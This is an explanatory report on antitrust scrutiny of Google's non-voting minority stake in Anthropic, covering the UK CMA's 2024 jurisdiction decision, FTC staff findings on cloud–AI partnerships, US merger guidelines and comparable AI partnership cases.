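# Antitrust Scrutiny of Google's Stake in Anthropic

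## What is Google's stake in Anthropic, and who can review a minority investment?

Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, owns a minority stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. Google also develops competing models, called Gemini, and this overlap has drawn the interest of antitrust authorities in more than one country. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) closed a review in November 2024 after finding that it had no jurisdiction. That same month, the US Justice Department asked a federal court to make Google sell its holdings in AI companies, but it dropped the request in March 2025. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic.

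### Investor, supplier, distributor and rival

Besides investing in Anthropic, Google rents computing capacity to it, sells its models to business customers and competes with it, according to the CMA's 2024 decision, *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC*.

Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that developers use to train and run AI models. Most developers rent it from cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) shares US antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. Its staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) explains that the chips also need buildings, fast networks to connect them, cooling and large amounts of power. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that the models then in training cost close to $1 billion and that the figure would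 move towards $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic rents Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and Nvidia chips that Google hosts. Anthropic's first stock-market prospectus included a commitment to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google Cloud by 2033, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026). A week later, an amended version raised the minimum to $121.3 billion, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

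Google distributes Claude through Vertex AI, a cloud service that offers both Google's models and other companies' models. The arrangement is not exclusive. Amazon offers Claude through a similar service, Bedrock, and Anthropic also sells directly. When a customer buys through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company bills the customer and passes the money to Anthropic after deducting fees. Sales through all the cloud companies grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

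Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude compete for software developers who build products on AI models and for ordinary chatbot users. The CMA also saw an overlap emerging in AI agents, which carry out tasks for users. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

FTC staff studied Google's partnership with Anthropic, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found agreements that require the developer to spend much of the investor's money on the investor's own cloud services, which they called "circular spending", but cautioned that not every term they described applied to every partnership. The CMA confirmed that Anthropic had made a compute commitment to Google by 2024 but redacted its size at the companies' request.

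### How the stake grew

Google announced a cloud partnership with Anthropic on 3 February 2023. Fortune (2023), citing the Financial Times, reported that Google was paying $300 million for a stake of roughly 10%. The two companies had already signed the first version of a side letter, a private contract giving Google extra rights, in October 2022.

In October 2023 Google agreed to invest up to $2 billion more in Anthropic, with $500 million at the start and $1.5 billion over time, according to Silicon Republic. The FTC staff, relying on the Wall Street Journal, put Google's investment earlier that year at $550 million, which presumably includes the $300 million. On 22 January 2025, the Financial Times reported a fresh investment of more than $1 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Google reportedly invests $1B+ in OpenAI rival Anthropic* (2025) described the $2 billion from 2023 as already paid, while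 a Reuters report carried by Zawya called it an existing commitment. Reuters' wording is safer because Google had agreed to pay most of the sum in stages.

Google has invested in Anthropic through non-voting shares and convertible notes. Non-voting shares carry a claim on a company's value but no vote in electing its directors. A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. The CMA found that Google's notes can convert only into non-voting shares, so conversion would increase Google's economic interest without giving it a vote.

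Anthropic calls its non-voting common stock Class N. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines these shares as identical to Class A shares, which carry one vote each, except in voting and conversion, and describes the holders as primarily strategic business partners. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so such a buyer could vote shares that Google could not.

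| Date | Amount | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | About $300 million, for roughly 10% | Non-voting shares |
| By October 2023 | $550 million for the year so far, probably including the $300 million | Split between shares and notes not public |
| October 2023 | Up to $2 billion: $500 million at first, $1.5 billion over time | Non-voting shares, according to press reports |
| January 2025 | More than $1 billion | Not public |
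| September 2025 (planned) | $750 million | Convertible debt |

If Google paid every sum in full, its payments before April 2026 totaled a little over $4.3 billion, about a ninth of the $40 billion maximum it later committed to.

Google's percentage stake in Anthropic grew much more slowly than its spending. Google started with roughly 10% for $300 million, and by March 2025 it had spent more than $3 billion to reach 14%. Each dollar bought a smaller share as Anthropic's valuation rose, according to press reports, from roughly $5 billion in February 2023 to about $60 billion in January 2025. Anthropic also issued new shares to other investors, which reduces the percentage held by any existing shareholder who does not buy more. The 2023 figures are only approximate, and they are inconsistent, since $300 million buys 6% of a company valued at $5 billion, not 10%.

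### What the court filings disclosed

The size of Google's holding was secret for two years. The CMA knew the percentage but redacted it from its published decision. The figure emerged through the Justice Department's case against Google over internet search. Anthropic had asked in February 2025 to take part in that case because the government's proposed order would have forced Google to sell its Anthropic shares. The New York Times obtained documents Anthropic had filed with the court and reported their contents in March 2025.

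Google owned 14% of Anthropic and could own at most 15%, according to the newspaper's report, which the technology writer Gruber (2026) quoted. Google had no voting rights, board seats or board observers, who may attend directors' meetings but not vote. DatacenterDynamics, citing the same coverage, reported that Google had invested more than $3 billion and planned to invest another $750 million that September through convertible debt.

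The 14% figure comes from Anthropic's own court submission, so it is better evidence than the earlier press estimates. *The Justice Department ends its attempt to make Google sell its AI* (Nover) gave 10% at about the same time, but that matches the figure from February 2023 and is probably out of date. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) was still relying on court documents for Google's share. Anthropic's November 2026 prospectus projected that Google would hold 13.7% after the stock listing.

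The purchase agreement that Google signed for the listing partly confirms the 15% ceiling. If the full purchase would take Google past a contractual ownership threshold, the parties can reduce the number of shares it buys, and Google puts the remaining money into a note instead. EconoTimes, which reported the clause, gave no percentage for the threshold, so the clause confirms that a limit existed in late 2026, but the 15% figure comes from the 2025 filings. The clause also shows how an investor close to its limit can use convertible debt to put in more money without adding to its shareholding until the debt converts. At the $60 billion valuation of January 2025, buying $750 million of shares would have added 1.25% of Anthropic, enough to take a 14% holder past 15%, while a loan of the same size would have added nothing before conversion.

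The evidence is strongest on votes and board seats, because the CMA independently reached the same finding. It used its legal powers to obtain documents from both companies and concluded that Google held a non-voting minority stake and had acquired no right to board representation. The claim that Google has no board observers rests only on the court filings.

Under the side letter, which the companies last revised in August 2024, Google may consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. These rights do not let Google outvote or veto anyone, and the CMA found that other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights.

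Amazon is in much the same position as Google. It doubled its investment in Anthropic to $8 billion in late 2024, supplies chips and cloud capacity, sells Claude through Bedrock and develops models of its own. Amazon does not disclose what percentage of Anthropic it owns. Fortune reported estimates in the mid-to-high teens, while the November 2026 prospectus projected 14.7% after the listing, also in Class N shares.

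### Merger review and court remedies

Two branches of competition law can apply to a minority stake like this one. They start from different facts, and a shareholder's lack of voting rights matters much more in one than in the other.

In a merger review, the authority asks whether a transaction gives one firm control or influence over another, and whether it is likely to harm competition. In the UK, the CMA can act only if the deal has created a "relevant merger situation", which requires the investor to have gained at least "material influence", the ability to materially affect the other company's commercial policy. Influence usually comes from votes and directors, but commercial dependence can also count, so a regulator examining Google's shares in Anthropic also has to read its cloud contracts. WilmerHale's *UK Merger Control in 2024/25* (2025), a law firm's review of recent cases, includes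 among its examples a company that comes to depend on its investor for compute and one that gives its investor exclusive distribution rights.

WilmerHale counted five AI partnerships that the CMA had investigated. In two of them, Google's with Anthropic and Microsoft's with the French developer Mistral, the CMA found no material influence. Google's stake was many times larger than Microsoft's, which was less than 1%, so the size of a stake evidently does not by itself determine whether the CMA finds material influence.

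Once a court has found that a firm broke antitrust law, it can order the firm to change its conduct or sell assets to restore competition. It can order the firm to sell shares in a company without proof that the firm controls that company. Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had broken the law through agreements that made it the default search engine on Apple and Mozilla browsers and on Android devices. Anthropic had no part in those agreements, but the Justice Department proposed that Google give up "any interest in any company that controls an 'AI Product'". MLex's *Anthropic 'blindsided' by DOJ remedy proposal in Google case, US court told* (2025) includes that phrase, which Anthropic quoted to the court. MediaPost's *Anthropic Wants To Weigh In On Google Search Monopoly Fight* explained that the proposal covered AI products because they could enter the search market. An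 appeal brief by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) dates the final judgment in the case to 5 December 2025.

Google's lack of voting rights helped put its stake in Anthropic outside the CMA's merger powers, but it did not prevent a request for a forced sale in the American case.

The bodies that hold these powers differ by jurisdiction:

- In the UK, the CMA both reviews mergers and issues orders against firms that it finds in breach of competition law, and those firms can appeal to a specialist tribunal.
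- In the US, the FTC and the Justice Department share merger enforcement, while federal judges decide what remedies to impose when the government proves a violation in court.
- In the EU, the European Commission reviews the largest mergers and can order remedies for breaches of competition law, subject to the EU courts, and national authorities handle many other cases.

Authorities can also investigate a partnership without taking either route. Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act allows the FTC to demand written answers from companies about their business and their relations with other firms. In January 2024 it sent such demands to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff published their findings a year later. The staff could not use the study to block or unwind anything, and they said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law.

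## How could a stake without votes weaken competition?

A shareholder without votes still gains when the company does well. If the shareholder also competes with that company, it recovers part of its loss when a customer switches to the rival. It may also learn the rival's plans, and it has bargaining power if it supplies the rival with something essential.

The US Justice Department and the FTC set out most of these risks in their 2023 Merger Guidelines, which explain how they assess deals. *Guideline 11*, on minority stakes, focuses on three effects: influence over the rival, a weaker incentive to compete with it, and access to its sensitive information. The agencies distinguish cross-ownership, a non-controlling stake in a competitor, from common ownership, in which one investor holds stakes in several competing firms. Google's stake in Anthropic is cross-ownership. The agencies believe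 such stakes can weaken competition even if nobody intends it, and they apply the same legal standard to them as to any other acquisition.

The FTC's study of AI partnerships is the best official source on investors that also supply their rivals with computing capacity. Guideline 11 does not discuss that situation.

### How the FTC studied the partnerships

The FTC's orders of January 2024 required the five companies to hand over their contracts, explain why they had made the deals, and show how far each investor influenced its partner, including on product releases, pricing and staff. The FTC also asked for internal analyses of the effect on competition, documents on the supply of AI inputs, and anything the companies had told other governments. FTC staff used answers received up to September 2024 and public information up to January 2025.

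FTC staff had access to internal documents, but they did not collect evidence from other market participants, which they said they would need to judge the effect on competition. They also removed names from most findings to protect trade secrets, so "at least one partnership" could mean any of the three.

The few details that named Google and Anthropic came from press reports. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud, more than the $2.55 billion that Google had invested or promised.

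### Influence over Anthropic's decisions

The Department of Justice and the FTC say that even a non-voting stake may give its holder a chance to "prevent, delay, or discourage important competitive initiatives". Google could do this most obviously through its consultation rights. If Anthropic planned to cut Claude's price for software developers and Google heard of it while advising management, Google could argue against the cut. Anthropic's managers might listen because they expect to need Google's money or chips again.

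FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's leaders consult with or advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. They cautioned that companies used such rights to different extents, and they published no example of Google changing an Anthropic decision. Microsoft had closer formal links to OpenAI, with an observer seat on OpenAI's board until 2024 and one person serving on both companies' boards for more than three years.

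The case against this theory is that Anthropic can ignore Google's advice, and Google cannot vote out the managers who do so. Google is also not the only investor with consultation rights. Amazon limits what Google could achieve, since it sells Claude through its own cloud and would resist any plan to favour Google's. Amazon is less of a safeguard for competition between models, because it develops them too and might also welcome weaker competition from Claude.

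### A weaker incentive to take Anthropic's customers

Google's stake can weaken its incentive to compete even if it has no influence over Anthropic. Suppose Google owns a share b of Anthropic, a fraction D of the customers Google loses switch to Claude, and Anthropic earns a profit margin of m on each of them. Google then recovers an average of b × D × m for every customer it loses.

Suppose a quarter of the customers Google loses switch to Claude, and Anthropic makes a profit of $10 a month on each. With its reported 14% stake, Google would recover an average of 0.14 × 0.25 × $10, or 35 cents a month, per lost customer. Google benefits even if Anthropic pays no dividends, because the extra profit makes Google's shares in Anthropic more valuable.

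A simple example shows how 35 cents could affect a price. If Google had 1,000 Gemini subscribers, earned $10 a month from each, and raised the price by $1, it would gain $1 from each subscriber who stayed and lose $10 on each one who left. The table shows how many subscribers Google could lose before the increase became unprofitable. All the inputs except the 14% are illustrative.

| Google's share of Anthropic | Lost subscribers who choose Claude | Google recovers per lost subscriber | Most subscribers Google can lose |
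|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | $0 | 90 |
| 14% | 25% | $0.35 | 93 |
| 14% | 50% | $0.70 | 97 |
| 100% | 25% | $2.50 | 117 |

In the 25% case, the stake changes Google's decision only if the price increase would drive away 91, 92 or 93 subscribers. Full ownership would matter far more, and it would also let Google raise the price of Claude.

The effect is stronger when Google targets Claude's customers. Each customer it wins from Claude brings in $10 but costs Anthropic $10. Google bears 14% of that loss, or $1.40, so its gain falls to $8.60. The agencies give a similar example in Guideline 11, in which a part-owner may decide not to develop a feature that would win customers from the rival, because the feature would reduce the value of its investment.

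The formula leaves out Google's role as a supplier. If a new Claude customer leads Anthropic to rent more of Google's chips, Google also earns a profit on the chips, and would even if it owned no shares. However, an extra Claude customer brings Google no extra cloud revenue until Anthropic's use exceeds the minimum it has agreed to pay for.

According to FTC staff, executives at a cloud company that they did not name agreed in a meeting that it made no sense to "double-spend" on generative AI when the company had already invested in a developer. This account is the closest thing to direct evidence that a stake weakens the incentive to compete. Google, however, has continued to develop Gemini, and in another document a cloud company noted that its partner still felt a "competitive threat" from it.

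Defenders of the investment can reply that if Google's money allowed Anthropic to train a model it could not otherwise have afforded, customers gained another strong competitor, and that could easily outweigh a small change in Google's incentives. The argument is much weaker if other investors would have provided the money, since Anthropic would then have competed just as hard without giving Google a stake. In the period that FTC staff studied, cloud companies were by far the largest source of both money and computing capacity for Anthropic and OpenAI, so Google would probably have been hard to replace, though Amazon was an obvious candidate.

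### Measuring the effect on concentration

Competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Two firms normally count as fully independent in the index unless they merge.

In 2000 the economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop published a version that accounts for partial ownership. For a "silent" stake, which gives its owner a share of profits but no control, the addition is:

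b × (Google's market share) × (Anthropic's market share) × 10,000

If Google owns 14% of Anthropic and the two have illustrative market shares of 20% and 30%, the stake adds 0.14 × 0.20 × 0.30 × 10,000, or 84 points. A full merger would add 1,200. The silent stake adds 7% as much, rather than 14%, because it changes Google's incentives but not Anthropic's. Anthropic owns no part of Google, so it gains nothing when a customer leaves for Gemini.

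Under the 2023 guidelines, the agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it adds more than 100 points and leaves the market above 1,800. The 84 points fall just short of the 100-point threshold, and the result would be 90 at Google's reported ownership ceiling of 15%. But the agencies wrote that threshold for the ordinary index, and Guideline 11 contains no numerical test for partial stakes, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

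The result also depends heavily on the market shares. If each firm had 30% of the market, the same stake would add 126 points; with shares of 10% and 20%, it would add 28. Claude's share among software developers may be very different from its share among ordinary chatbot users, so the choice of market could decide the answer. Amazon's stake would add another 22 points, for a total of 106, assuming the 14.7% stake projected in Anthropic's prospectus and a 5% market share for Amazon's own models.

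The theory behind the measure fits Claude and Gemini poorly because it assumes that firms sell much the same product and compete by deciding how much to produce. Claude and Gemini differ in quality and price, many customers use both, and new models can change market shares within months. The measure also ignores sensitive information, Anthropic's dependence on Google's chips and any benefit from Google's investment. It can show that a stake deserves a closer look, but it cannot predict whether prices will rise.

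### Access to sensitive information

Google could use Anthropic's secrets without having any say in its decisions. If Google knew about a planned price cut, it could match the cut on the same day, and Anthropic would win fewer customers. Anthropic would expect this and have less reason to cut its price. The Department of Justice and the FTC also warn that information can help two rivals coordinate, especially if it flows in both directions.

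FTC staff found that cloud companies received a good deal of information from developers. At least one cloud company could see how many customers bought directly from its partner, and one tracked its partner's weekly revenue. At least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. One cloud company described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure.

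Some of the information was useful for building competing models. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, and at least one saw the partnership as a "bridge" until its own models caught up. One company called the employees it exchanged with its partner "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. Another document mentioned the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. The concern is therefore realistic for this kind of partnership, but staff removed the companies' names, so the findings are not evidence that Google did any of these things.

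Google also sells Claude next to Gemini on Vertex AI, and the operator of such a service can see which models its customers use. At least one of the cloud companies in the study compared the use of its own models with that of other developers' models and relied on the results in business decisions. Google would still have access to this information if it sold its Anthropic stake.

Sharing information can also improve the products. Developers tell cloud companies what they need from future chips, and one participant estimated that this work had given the cloud companies more performance for their money. Engineers from both sides also met regularly to fix faults that were delaying the developers. Whether sharing harms competition therefore depends largely on who at Google receives the information. Data centre planners need to know how much capacity Anthropic will want next year, but the people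 who set Gemini's prices do not.

### Leverage through compute, distribution and money

Google's power as a supplier could harm competition in several ways, not all of which would hurt Anthropic. Google might keep scarce chips for itself and Anthropic, leaving other developers short. It might use Anthropic's dependence to get better terms or discourage it from competing hard. Or Anthropic's spending commitment might deprive other cloud companies of a very large customer, making it harder for them to grow.

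Chips were scarce during the study period. In 2023 one cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of capacity, and developers reported waiting months for chips from the major cloud companies. FTC staff did not establish that the partnerships had caused the shortage. They said any harm would depend on the available alternatives and on competition among cloud companies and among developers.

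Switching clouds can take a developer a long time. At the time of the study, Google's TPUs were available only through Google's cloud, and a developer that moves to another type of chip has to rewrite the software that works directly with the chip. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving them 17 months later.

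Contracts can also tie a developer to its investor. At least one partnership effectively required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud equal to those it sold directly, so it could not release a new model on its own service first or attract customers there with a substantially better one. Spending commitments may have a similar effect if the developer must stay with the cloud company to receive its next investment. FTC staff did not say whether Google's contract with Anthropic contained such terms.

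However, several suppliers compete for Anthropic's business. Anthropic has committed roughly $276 billion to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, with about 44% of it going to Google. Having two other suppliers to turn to if Google treats it badly should improve Anthropic's bargaining position when it buys additional capacity, but it helps less with capacity that Anthropic has already committed to pay for.

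Cloud companies may also offer money on terms that ordinary investors cannot match. One of them reasoned that if its partner ran out of funds, it could use the data centres built for the partner itself or rent them to someone else. Some partners received discounts much larger than certain advertised ones, though staff could not tell how these compared with the discounts other large customers negotiated. Discounted capacity helps a young developer compete, but it also makes the developer more dependent on the company that provides it.

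### The split at the FTC and the status of the guidelines

Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the partnerships could lock in developers, deprive start-ups of important inputs and reveal sensitive information, according to the agency's announcement. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak voted to publish the FTC's report but dissented from its section on possible harm to competition.

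Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and advised readers to skip the section or treat it "with tremendous skepticism". But Ferguson also described AI as possibly the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the big technology firms, and urged the FTC to prevent those firms from weakening that challenge by controlling AI developers.

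Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared Ferguson's objections but accepted that the report left no doubt that Google, Amazon and Microsoft play a significant role in shaping AI markets. Holyoak also wanted the FTC to consider whether contracts between such companies could lead to restrictions on speech.

*FTC Investigates AI Collusion*, from the Lexington Institute, a think tank, dismissed the FTC staff report as having no disturbing findings. But the report did not clear the partnerships, because staff had not assessed whether they were legal.

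Ferguson soon became FTC chairman, and on 18 February 2025 he told staff to continue using the 2023 guidelines until the agency adopted any revisions (Ferguson 2025, *Merger Guidelines*). Assefi gave the Justice Department's antitrust staff similar instructions the same day (Assefi 2025, *Use of the 2023 Merger Guidelines*). The guidelines would apply there "until further notice" (quoted in MLex, *DOJ antitrust division to continue to use 2023 M&A guidelines*). Almost a year later, an FTC lawyer said that they were helping the agency assess AI mergers (Brown 2026, *US FTC leaning on merger guidelines to assess AI deals*).

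The agencies' advice on cooperation between competitors is less settled. They withdrew their 2000 guidelines at the end of the Biden administration. In February 2026 they asked for public comments on a replacement that might cover information sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

The FTC has since acted against the risks of share ownership between rivals in another industry. Newsroom America's *FTC Finalizes Order Resolving Antitrust Concerns Over Beretta-Ruger Stock Purchase Deal* (2026) reported that the agency finalized an order in November 2026 over a share purchase agreement between the gun makers Beretta and Ruger. According to the FTC's summary, the order prohibits Beretta from putting anyone on Ruger's board who is not independent of Beretta. Google has no right to appoint Anthropic directors, so the same restriction would not change its relationship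 with Anthropic.

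## Why did the UK regulator close its review in 2024?

The CMA closed its review because it found that Google had not gained enough influence over Anthropic's commercial decisions for the deal to count as a merger under UK law. The CMA can assess a deal's effect on competition only if the deal is a merger, so it never decided whether Google's stake weakens competition. The case ended at Phase 1, the first stage of review, and did not go to an in-depth Phase 2 investigation.

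### How the review began

On 18 April 2024, during its inquiry into Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, the CMA learned of the rights Google held under its side letter with Anthropic. Google and Anthropic had signed the first version of the letter 18 months earlier.

The CMA sent Google its first questions on 13 June. According to the timetable in its *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024), the CMA invited public comments from 30 July to 13 August, opened the formal inquiry on 24 October, announced its decision on 19 November and published the full text on 24 December. The formal stage took less than four weeks, but the CMA had already been collecting evidence for more than four months when it began.

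The companies had not asked for a review. A CMA unit that looks for deals to investigate flagged the partnership because it saw a reasonable chance that an investigation would find both a merger and a substantial lessening of competition.

The CMA assessed five elements of the partnership together: Google's non-voting shares, its convertible notes, its supply of compute to Anthropic, its distribution of Claude on Vertex AI, and other rights, such as consultation. The compute arrangement was not exclusive, and neither was the distribution agreement, which the companies signed in March 2024.

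The CMA looked at the whole relationship because an investor with little power under any one agreement might still have real influence through all of them combined.

### The three conditions for jurisdiction

Before the CMA can treat a completed deal as a relevant merger situation, it has to establish three things:

1. **Control:** two businesses have "ceased to be distinct", meaning that they have come under common ownership or control.
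2. **Size:** the target's UK turnover exceeds £70 million (Parliament has since raised the figure), or the two businesses together account for at least 25% of the supply of some product or service in the UK and the deal increased that share.
3. **Time:** no more than four months have passed since the deal took place or since the material facts about it came out, whichever is later.

The standard of proof at Phase 1 is low. The CMA can send a deal to Phase 2 if it believes that it "is or may be the case" that a merger has taken place and may harm competition. When it closed the Google case, the CMA said it did not believe the deal met even this low standard on control.

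UK law recognises three levels of control, which the CMA explained most fully in a later decision, *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). The highest is a controlling interest, or legal control. Below it is de facto control, where an investor can determine a company's policy in practice. The lowest is material influence, where the investor can affect that policy but not dictate it. "Policy" means how the company runs its business, including its strategy and its ability to set and achieve commercial goals. The ability to influence policy is enough, even if the investor has not used it.

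An investor can have material influence with a minority of the votes. In a UK company, major changes such as rewriting the articles of association require a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than 25% can block one. A shareholder with 20% can also block one if only 75% of all votes are cast, because its share is then more than a quarter of the votes cast.

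Consultancy work and debt can also give an investor influence. A lender may have material influence if it can threaten to withdraw a loan whenever the company pursues a policy the lender dislikes. The CMA may also consider whether a company would avoid certain strategies because it expects them to cause conflict with the investor. This last factor is closest to the concern that Anthropic might compete less hard against a company whose chips and money it needs.

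### Shares, board seats and advice

Google had no voting rights in Anthropic and no right to board seats, but the CMA also checked whether Google could influence the board through the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove some of its directors. Anthropic told the CMA that, to its knowledge, none of the trustees worked or had ever worked at Google.

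The CMA accepted that consultation rights could, in principle, help an investor influence a company's commercial policy, but it gave three reasons for thinking that Google's had not. Other investors had the same or similar rights, their interests might differ from Google's, and there was no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests in practice. Anthropic also said that it did not base its strategy on how it might affect its investors' other businesses. The CMA concluded that Google was unlikely to have material influence through its consultation rights alone, though it did not treat the other investors' rights as decisive.

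Google's reputation could also have given it influence, because managers and fellow shareholders may follow an investor with exceptional expertise even if it cannot outvote them. The CMA acknowledged that Google had a strong position throughout the supply chain for AI models. But Amazon also had considerable expertise and status, and most other shareholders were sophisticated investors or had technical expertise. The CMA found nothing in the internal documents to suggest that Google was trying to influence Anthropic's commercial policy, or that Anthropic and its shareholders gave Google's expertise special weight in strategic decisions.

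### Compute, distribution and funding

In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024), the CMA had already explained how a supplier could gain material influence over an AI developer. A contract for compute or distribution may be enough if it makes the developer so dependent that the supplier can affect its commercial policy. Warning signs include exclusivity that locks the developer in and terms that restrict its commercial freedom, such as limits on how it can make money from its intellectual property.

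The CMA found that Anthropic appeared to have arranged its supplies to avoid depending on any one company. Amazon was its primary cloud provider in 2023, customers could buy Claude through several channels, and Anthropic continued to raise money from a range of investors. No term in the agreements gave Google material influence, for example by requiring Google's consent before Anthropic could take a particular step.

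The CMA looked for signs of pressure in the companies' internal documents rather than assuming that Google lacked influence because the contracts were non-exclusive. It found significant contact between the companies, but most of it was technical and concerned the compute and distribution agreements. Technical knowledge of the kind that worried FTC staff could help Google compete, but it would not by itself give Google influence over Anthropic, so it could not settle whether the CMA had jurisdiction.

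Finally, the CMA looked for any other source of influence in the contracts and documents and found none.

This reasoning relies heavily on evidence of what Google had done, which is a weakness because the legal test is what Google was able to do. A supplier may have leverage it has never needed to use, and documents from a period of good relations are weak evidence of what would happen in a serious dispute. The evidence about Amazon is more useful because a developer with another, larger supplier is harder to threaten. But the amount of protection Amazon offered would depend on how quickly Anthropic could have moved its work there.

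### What the CMA redacted

The published decision leaves out many of the facts outsiders would need to check the CMA's conclusion. The CMA removed the size of Google's stake, the sums Google had invested and lent, the size of Anthropic's compute commitment, and the proportions of Anthropic's compute that came from Google and Amazon. Readers can see that Amazon was the primary cloud provider, but not how much more compute it supplied than Google. Anthropic would look much more dependent on Google if Google supplied 40% of its compute than if it supplied 5%.

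The CMA also removed some of the subjects on which Google could consult Anthropic, the names of other investors with similar rights, two items from its list of Google's rights under the side letter, and one point from its analysis of shareholder influence.

One redaction concerns an agreement between the companies that apparently relates to Google's shareholding. Google described it to the CMA on 3 October 2024, three weeks before the formal inquiry opened, and the CMA mentioned it when discussing Google's influence as a shareholder. It could be the 15% ownership cap revealed in the American court filings in 2025, but nothing public confirms this.

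### Turnover, market share and the time limit

Anthropic's UK turnover did not exceed £70 million, so the partnership failed the turnover test. The CMA considered whether the partnership met the size condition through the share of supply test instead, partly because Gemini and Claude were two of the leading AI models in the world. It left the question undecided because Google did not have material influence over Anthropic anyway.

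The CMA's finding on influence made it unnecessary to pursue the point about two leading models. Computer Weekly's *CMA clears Google over Anthropic partnership* wrongly attributed this to Anthropic's low turnover. Turnover and share of supply are alternative tests, so low turnover could not have ended the inquiry by itself.

The four-month limit is harder to explain, because Google's main investments had been public since 2023 and the CMA sent its first questions only in June 2024. The law firm Weil believes that the CMA relied on the side letter, treating the unpublished version of August 2024 as a new event that restarted the four-month period. The CMA did not say this in its published decision, but the dates are consistent with it. If the period had run from 18 April, when the CMA first learned of the rights, it would have ended in August, two months before the formal inquiry opened.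 Counting from the August version would have moved the deadline to December, after the decision.

Weil objected that the letter did not appear material to the outcome, and warned that companies in other partnerships could face the same treatment whenever they revise a private agreement. The objection is only partly convincing, because the consultation rights came from the side letter and the CMA examined them closely before deciding they were not enough. Still, if Weil is right about the time limit for reviews, a company cannot be sure that publicity about its investment will protect it from a later one.

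### How the other AI cases were decided

The CMA examined five AI partnerships between December 2023 and March 2025. It found that it had no jurisdiction over four of them, but not always for the same reason.

| Partnership | Decision | Control | Size | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral | May 2024 | No material influence | Not decided | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and Inflection | September 2024 | Microsoft had acquired part of Inflection's business | Met | Cleared after a review of competition |
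| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Not decided | Neither test met | No jurisdiction |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | Turnover test not met; share of supply not decided | No jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no increase to de facto control | Not decided | No jurisdiction |

Microsoft's partnership with Mistral was the easiest case. Microsoft had invested €15 million in Mistral's convertible bonds, as part of a €120 million fundraising. If the bonds converted at Mistral's latest valuation of about $2 billion, Microsoft would own less than 1% of the company. Microsoft had no board seat or special veto rights, and its contract covered what the CMA called a relatively modest part of Mistral's compute. Mistral also sold its models through other companies and on its own platform. The CMA's *Microsoft /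 Mistral AI partnership merger inquiry* (2024) shows that, after two weeks of public comments, the formal inquiry opened on 16 May and closed the next day.

Amazon's partnership with Anthropic is the closest comparison with Google's. In *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA described a $4 billion investment through notes that could convert into non-voting shares. Amazon supplied compute, sold Claude, and could use Anthropic's models in its own services. It also had consultation rights and a right to raise concerns with Anthropic about significant business issues.

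The CMA said that rights and contracts like these could contribute to material influence, but it did not decide whether Amazon had it. Anthropic's UK turnover was too low, and although the CMA tried various descriptions of the companies' products and various ways of measuring their shares, none met the share of supply test. In the Google case, the CMA decided the question of influence but not the question of market share.

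*Microsoft and OpenAI* shows that an investor can have material influence without the right to appoint a director. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion, had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of compute, and held an exclusive licence, with limited exceptions, to OpenAI's intellectual property. Its formal governance rights were mostly ordinary protections for a financial investor, yet the CMA found that it had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. Google's lack of board seats therefore could not have been enough to settle the Anthropic case. The CMA also needed to find that Anthropic was less dependent on Google than OpenAI was on Microsoft.

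In its OpenAI inquiry, the CMA examined whether Microsoft's influence had grown into de facto control. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, then reinstated him within days, after Microsoft offered jobs to him and OpenAI's staff. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had influenced these events but had not driven them. By early 2025 OpenAI had also raised money from other investors and gained more freedom to obtain compute elsewhere. The CMA found that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but not the power to determine OpenAI's policy.

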